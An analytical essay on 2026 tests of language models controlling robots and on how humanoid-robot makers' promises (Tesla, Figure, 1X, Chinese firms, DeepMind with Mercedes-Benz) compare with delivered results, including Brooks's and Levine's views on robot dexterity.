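Astra changed many researchers' minds. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026), of MIT, listed three common objections to letting language models control robots: the models are too slow, understand space badly and lack a grasp of physical causes. He attributed the second objection to Li and the third to LeCun. He wrote that these limits were "starting to melt away", but that robots controlled by language models were still far worse than dedicated systems. The results below come from four different tests and don't form a single trend.

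| Test in 2026 | Best result for a general model | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm in a kitchen (Anthropic, July) | Claude Mythos Preview completed 5.5% of tasks | The simulation waited for the model |
| Picking up and placing objects (Nvidia researchers, October) | GPT-6 Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time | It took about 18.6 seconds to choose an action, against a few hundredths of a second for a specialised model |
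| 16 tasks with two real arms (XDOF, November) | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time | It still failed in most attempts |
| Simulated humanoid, ten tasks (Artificial Analysis, November) | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes | No model could do the laundry |

XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, ran each of its tasks 30 times on real machines. Two months earlier, the previous version of Astra had succeeded 19.6% of the time. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the new version tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

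The humanoid test is the most useful one for the embodiment debate because it includes both reasoning and manual work. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a head camera. The model practised each task five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 of its 100 episodes and OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

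GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode of four of the ten tasks: walking to a goal, playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. These account for 40 of its 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes (35%) on the other six tasks, which included moving a box to a shelf, pouring water through a coffee dripper and loading a dishwasher. All the models together got five dishes into the rack in 90 episodes, and none finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

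The result is clear for the definition claim, because a system that can't load a washing machine isn't AGI if AGI includes housework. For the learning claim, the pattern matters more than the total. The models did best when they had to work out an answer and then make a few precise movements, and worst with soft or awkward objects. That fits the view of Xu and others that general models can identify and locate objects but can't predict how they will bend, slip or fall. It also fits the simpler explanation that the models have had little training in controlling hands.

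Defenders can also point to the five practice rounds. A model that tries a task, sees what went wrong and writes itself a note is learning from physical interaction, if only in a simulation and for a short time. Astra also learned this way when an OpenAI employee had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, since its last attempts were much better than its first. But Tellez argues for a strict theory of embodiment, in which web data can't provide understanding because it contains none of the robot's own actions. If so, a few practice rounds should have been far too few for a model trained mostly on other data to play the piano in a new room. He could answer that Astra plays without understanding, but then the theory no longer predicts what robots will be able to do.

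Experts have also overestimated how much sensing a robot needs. Benjie Holson designed a set of manual challenges for humanoids and expected some of them, such as putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter, to require a sense of force. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence's robots did them by vision alone, after people had demonstrated the tasks by controlling robots remotely. This is evidence against the need for touch data that Brooks and Cosima du Pasquier described, at least for those tasks. It also supports Levine's view that robot data is valuable, because the demonstrations were performed on robots.

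Progress since September has been unusually fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many tests into an index, in which language models now rank first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot model. Playground has tracked five of these tests since January 2025. The share of their tasks that the best system could do reliably, meaning at least four times out of five, rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% by November. Playground sells evaluations to robot developers and gains from excitement about robots, but it also reports that robots remain slow and that most real-world tasks are unsolved. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), Princeton doctoral student Zeyu Shen says that Astra would not "just take over everything". It reacts too slowly to sudden changes, and it is far too large to run on a robot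 that loses its internet connection.

These are objections to using Astra as a product. They matter for the market claim because they affect who will earn money from physical work, but a system can be slow and still have general intelligence.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of Astra's skill came from data from bodies. 定焦One's article cites a report by the bank Nomura that OpenAI has bought about 10 million hours of data on physical tasks, around 70% of the American market. If OpenAI trained Astra on much of it, the model's success with robots partly supports the learning claim, at least in the weaker form that AI needs data from bodies. If it didn't, the skill came mostly from text, images and ordinary video, which would be strong evidence against the learning claim.

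The purchase suggests that OpenAI values physical data, but perhaps only for controlling robots. Jin Ge, who runs a Chinese robotics company, told 定焦One that such data also improves a language model's other abilities. OpenAI could check this by training two versions of a model, one with the physical data and one without, and comparing them on mathematics and office work. The result would be very valuable to its competitors, which gives OpenAI a good reason not to publish it.

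## How do promises about humanoid robots compare with what was delivered?

Promises about humanoid robots are easier to check than claims about AGI, because outsiders can count robots but can't see OpenAI's training data. Makers of humanoids also give numbers and dates more often than AI developers do, so the deadlines for many of their promises have already passed. However, companies usually publish how many robots they have built or shipped, while their promises about labour depend on how many can work unaided. A robot can leave the factory without a buyer, a buyer can own one that does no work, and a robot that does work may have a person controlling it from another room.

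### Tesla's moving date

Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid robot in August 2021, with a dancer in a bodysuit standing in for it. He has since made several forecasts about the robot, now called Optimus.

| Date | Musk's forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Useful work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024, and perhaps sales to other companies by the end of 2025 | Neither happened on time |
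| January 2025 | Tesla plans about 10,000 robots for 2025 and will probably build several thousand | In January 2026 he said that none was doing useful factory work |
| October 2026 | First deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| December 2026 | Large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

*Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？*, a column by 尝鲜派 (2026), reports the January 2026 admission, and EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* gives the newest date. The first outside sales were supposedly 20 months away in April 2024 and 14 months away in October 2026, so the wait had shortened by six months over a period of 30 months. If the date kept slipping at that rate, the first customer would get a robot in about 2032.

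That extrapolation is probably too pessimistic, because Tesla now has a production line. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reported in September that the company was building several hundred robots a week, but that their hands broke and their AI coped badly with unfamiliar tasks. Musk largely confirmed this a month later, saying that the AI, hands and durability all needed more work and that reaching about 20,000 robots a week would take at least a year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Tesla also plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy", which means many of the first robots will produce training data rather than goods.

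Musk had good reason to sound more optimistic about Optimus than he did on Tesla's results call. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Tesla's net profit had fallen 43% from a year earlier, which made the robot more important to Tesla's growth story. The same results gave no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue. Musk's caution is therefore better evidence about the robot than his earlier enthusiasm.

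Musk also has a personal stake in how many robots Tesla delivers. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award of up to about 424 million shares, divided into 12 parts. To earn each part, he has to reach one target for Tesla's market value and one for its business. One of the business targets is to deliver a million robots, which would take 50 weeks at 20,000 a week but about 48 years at 400 a week. A bold forecast can help Musk reach a market-value target, since it may persuade investors to pay more for the shares, but only deliveries count towards the robot target. The award counts any mobile AI product except a vehicle, so the robots don't have to be humanoids.

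### Figure's work at BMW

Figure, a Californian start-up, agreed in January 2024 to put humanoids into BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, later described a fleet of robots doing end-to-end work there. In April 2025 a BMW spokesman told Fortune that only one Figure robot was working at a time, loading metal parts in the body shop, and that until recently it had practised outside production hours. Adcock disputed the article and threatened legal action.

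Data published since then fit BMW's description better than Adcock's. In November 2025 Figure reported that over 11 months its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, contributing to more than 30,000 cars. BMW later gave the same numbers. One 10-hour shift every weekday adds up to about 2,300 hours in 11 months, so a single robot working a little over half that time could have done all the work, although several may have taken turns.

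The robot worked on a live production line, which few humanoids had done by then. But its job was to load three parts per car, and "contributing to 30,000 cars" sounds like much more than that.

### 1X and its remote operators

In March 2025, Bernt Børnich of 1X expected NEO, the company's home robot, to be in a few hundred to a few thousand homes by the end of the year. In October, the company started taking orders instead, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and promised the first deliveries for 2026.

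Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the sale opened. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot during every chore she saw, and it took about five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher. Børnich told her that early customers would have to accept operators seeing into their homes, because 1X needs the data. Buyers can choose when an operator may connect.

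1X was open about using human operators to help NEO, so it did not deceive its customers, but their help makes sales a poor measure of what the robot can do alone. Paying operators also limits profits. If an operator costs $15 an hour, 33 hours of help a month would use up the whole subscription fee. The key measure is how many hours of human help each robot needs, and whether that number falls.

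Large orders can also be less independent than they look. 1X announced a plan in December 2025 to supply up to 10,000 robots to companies owned by the investment firm EQT, whose venture fund already held shares in 1X.

### What a robot video can hide

Other companies have been slower to mention the people operating their robots. In January 2024 Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus robot folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a person's hand at the edge of the picture, moving in time with the robot's, and Musk added that Optimus could not yet do this on its own. That October, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event. Many guests did not realise that people were remotely controlling much of what the robots did.

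A video can mislead even if the robot is fully autonomous, because the company chooses which attempt to publish. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists a 32% success rate for a task with a dustpan in July 2026. A team that filmed ten attempts at that rate would have a

1 − 0.68¹⁰ ≈ 98%

chance of getting at least one good video. DeepMind published the rate, so nobody had to guess it from the video.

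The setting of a demonstration can also make a robot look more capable than it is. Brooks points out in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that Figure promoted its plan to train robots for messy homes with videos of unusually tidy rooms. A robot may also have practised with the same cup in the same place hundreds of times. Musk complained in October that many humanoid demonstrations use scripted routines that would fail elsewhere, and promised a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed.

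Long, unedited recordings are more informative than short, edited clips. In June 2025 Figure published an hour of continuous footage of a robot sorting packages, so viewers could count its mistakes. But they had to trust that nobody was controlling the robot and that Figure had not picked the best hour from several. Buyers learn more by bringing their own objects and watching the robot handle them all day.

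### What Chinese makers have delivered

Chinese companies account for more than 97% of the world's humanoid robot shipments, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Counts of the total differ. The table gives five for the first half of 2026, from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) and 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

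| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000 by Chinese makers |
| Zhang Feng, head of a Chinese industry body | More than 40,000 by Chinese makers |

The two highest counts come from Chinese industry groups, which benefit from large numbers. Their counts may also include machines that the research firms leave out, such as robots on wheels. Growth was very fast by any count, and IDC's figure was more than five times its total for the same period of 2025.

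AgiBot, the largest maker, says it shipped 9,700 humanoids in those six months and had built 20,000 in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its revenue in that period was about $300 million, so its robots sold for at most $31,000 each on average. Unitree earned a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, though it also sells robot dogs. Both companies have shown they can manufacture humanoids and find buyers, which Tesla has yet to do.

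But few buyers were replacing workers. In the first nine months of 2025, nearly three quarters of Unitree's humanoid revenue came from research and education, and only about a tenth from industrial use. A university may want a robot for research precisely because robots can't yet do much. The mix may be changing, since by August 2026 leading Chinese makers were using robots on trial factory lines. But none of the five counts measures how many robots do a paid job without an operator.

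In November 2025 Li Chao, a spokeswoman for China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said that the country had more than 150 humanoid makers and needed to prevent a bubble. More than half of them were start-ups or companies from other industries. She worried that the makers would flood the market with very similar robots and squeeze out research. The agency had an interest in sounding positive, because it was setting up a fund meant to attract about a trillion yuan for new technologies, including embodied AI. A bubble can grow for years while sales rise, so the multiplication of shipments since her warning doesn't show that she was wrong.

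### A billion humanoids by 2050

Investment banks expect the market for humanoid robots to become enormous. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that people would be using about 13 million humanoids in 2035 and more than a billion in 2050, when annual revenue, including parts and maintenance, would be about $5 trillion. It expected about 90% of them to do industrial and commercial work. It also expected the price of a humanoid in rich countries to fall from about $200,000 in 2024 to $50,000 in 2050.

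Suppose that about 75,000 humanoids are in use at the end of 2026, which is roughly what IDC's count would imply if sales kept rising. The number would then have to grow by

(13,000,000 ÷ 75,000)^(1/9) − 1 ≈ 77% a year

until 2035, and by about 34% a year for the next 15 years. The number of ordinary industrial robots grew by about 12% a year in the decade to 2024. Humanoids are now growing much faster than either forecast rate, but from a tiny base and with buyers who mostly want them for research.

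The most important assumption is about the robots' ability, not market growth. In its earlier study of the United States, Morgan Stanley estimated how much of the work in hundreds of occupations a humanoid could do, and concluded that about 40% of employees had jobs a humanoid could do to some degree. This method produces a large market if one assumes robot hands that work about as well as a person's, which nobody has built yet. Even so, the bank's forecast is modest next to Musk's claim that Optimus could bring in $30 trillion.

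Morgan Stanley can earn fees and trading commissions from robot makers' shares. It helped take Tesla public in 2010 and led the loans for Musk's purchase of Twitter. Analysts with conflicts of interest have tended to inflate long-range forecasts like this one. The bank's short-term forecasts, however, have been too low. In January 2026 it expected sales of 28,000 humanoids in China that year, and IDC counted more than 19,000 there in the first six months.

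### Brooks's case for a long wait

Rodney Brooks thinks robot hands will take far longer to develop than the banks and founders assume. His September 2025 essay on dexterity starts from three successes of machine learning: transcribing speech, labelling images and producing text. Brooks argues that in each case the engineers relied on earlier knowledge of what people need to sense, although many people believe they simply fed raw data into a network and let it learn. Speech systems first cut sound into short frames and divide it into frequency bands, using methods developed for telephone networks. Image systems arrange a camera's output in a grid and search every part of it for the same patterns, a design based on research into the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models start from writing, which people invented to carry words over distance and time.

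Figure and Tesla planned to train their humanoids mainly on videos of people using their hands. These videos contain no touch data, and nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Brooks considers the plan "probably dumb" and an expensive mistake.

Brooks supports the argument with experiments on people. In videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and takes about four times as long, although she can see everything and still feel forces in her muscles. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. Most training teaches a robot which movement to make in response to what it senses at that moment, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust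 it.

Brooks predicts that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He bases the date on a rule of thumb rather than on his argument about touch. The rule is that a robot technology needs at least ten years after a convincing laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time, and he thinks nobody has given that demonstration yet. The rule is drawn from how past robots developed, so it would fail if AI made the engineering much faster.

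Walking is another obstacle because robots can fall. A robot twice as tall weighs about eight times as much, so a fall that is harmless in a small humanoid can badly injure someone next to a full-sized one. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away. In the comments under his essay, a reader who appears to work for the humanoid maker Agility Robotics estimated that a robot safe enough to leave its fenced area in a factory would be ready in 24 months, or by about September 2027, and called that estimate conservative. Brooks replied that every timeline seems conservative until it is missed.

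#### His record and his interest

Since January 2018 Brooks has published dated predictions about technology and graded them every New Year's Day. He predicted then that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030. In January 2026 he added that robot hands used outside the laboratory would still be far worse than human hands beyond 2036. Neither prediction can be checked yet. He was right that self-driving cars would spread much more slowly than their makers promised, though he admits that language models surprised him. Many of his predictions say that something will not happen before a certain year. Because new technology is usually late, someone who knew little about robots could also have done well with such predictions.

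Brooks also has money at stake. His company, Robust AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he recalls investors asking why it bothered when humanoids would take over most jobs within two years. The company would find it easier to raise money if investors lost faith in humanoids. Brooks has also sold robots that he counts as humanoids. His earlier company, Rethink Robotics, sold thousands of two-armed factory robots but still closed in 2018.

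### What robot-learning researchers answer

Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn, who co-founded Physical Intelligence, have evidence that cameras can do more than Brooks expects. In 2023 they and two colleagues built ALOHA, a system with cheap robot arms, simple two-fingered grippers, four cameras and no touch sensors. After about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, the arms opened a small plastic cup of sauce or slotted a battery into a remote control in 80% to 90% of attempts. Physical Intelligence later used vision alone to complete several challenges set by Benjie Holson, Brooks's colleague at Robust AI.

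A robot trained this way can sometimes see what a person would feel. If a battery catches on the edge of its slot, a wrist camera shows it tilt. Readers of Brooks's essay raised similar objections. One noted that sceptics had once expected language models to fail because the models never see or touch the things words refer to, and suggested that enough video might likewise make up for missing touch. The reader added that nobody has anything like an internet's worth of data on hand movements.

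Levine proposes to address that shortage by letting robots produce the data. His company, Physical Intelligence, reported in November 2025 that its robots more than doubled their hourly output on some of the hardest tasks, and failed about half as often, when they learned from corrections and their own practice. In a podcast interview that autumn, Levine said robots might be able to run a household by around 2030. Physical Intelligence was worth $5.6 billion by the end of that year, so he has at least as much to gain from predicting an early date as Brooks has from predicting a late one.

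The two sides mostly disagree about which tasks count. Brooks told a reader that people can reach into a bag, recognise objects they can't see and pull out the right one, and that many factory workers do something similar all day. Cameras can't replace touch in that work. But a robot maker can earn money without matching every human skill, and a factory can often rearrange its parts so that a camera sees them. Brooks replies that the companies promise robots that will fit into existing jobs without such changes. He is right about the promise, but a company could break it and still have a good business.

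### The trial at Mercedes-Benz

On November 10, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new Google DeepMind model for controlling robots. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids used it to sort parts on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots took loose metal brackets from a bin in the order the line needed them and placed them in the right containers. One model tracked the job while another moved the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said performance dropped only slightly when the robots moved to the real lines.

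This is a harder test than a video from a tidy room, but DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or the speed of the line, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If 96% means 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. If it means 960 in 1,000, the range is about 95% to 97%.

It is also unclear what counted as one success. If it was one bracket, and the robot handled 72 an hour, the average rate at which Figure's robots loaded parts at BMW, a 96% success rate would mean about three mistakes an hour. At the 99.9% that Brooks considers the mark of a mature product, the robot would make one mistake about every 14 hours. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) quotes a reader who said that on an assembly line the other 4% is what matters.

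The model was much less reliable at some laboratory tasks. It succeeded 93% of the time at closing a toolbox and 75% at taking down a hanging cup, but only 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. DeepMind reported that the earlier model in its comparison had never managed the dustpan task. But Humanoid.guide had listed 32% for a dustpan task in July, so the two tests probably used different robots or set-ups, and the jump from zero may exaggerate the progress. In July, simple grippers had also done better than five-fingered hands on many tasks, which raises the question of why a factory would pay for the hands.

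DeepMind's staff have been fairly candid about the limits of its robots. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, called the July model a milestone towards "solving AGI in the physical world", but also wrote that it still had to become faster and more precise to match human dexterity. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at the company, had strong commercial reasons to claim that true dexterity was close, but according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, he said it remained a distant goal.

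The trial leaves the argument about touch unresolved. Metal brackets are rigid and easy to see, so handling them doesn't require much touch sensing. The July model worked with a hand whose maker builds touch sensors into the fingertips, but neither Gasgoo nor 凤凰网科技 says whether the robots at Mercedes-Benz used data from such sensors. If they did, their success would partly support Brooks, who objects to training on video alone.

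The trial also doesn't test Brooks's prediction about profit, because it is still a proof of concept. All three partners have a financial interest in making it look good, since Sacra's *Google Shadow Robotics Partnership* lists Google as an investor in Apptronik, and Mercedes-Benz bought a stake in 2025. The robots were still on trial 32 months after Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz announced their partnership in March 2024. If Mercedes-Benz bought them in large numbers because they cost less than the alternatives, that would count against Brooks's prediction far more than a higher success rate would.
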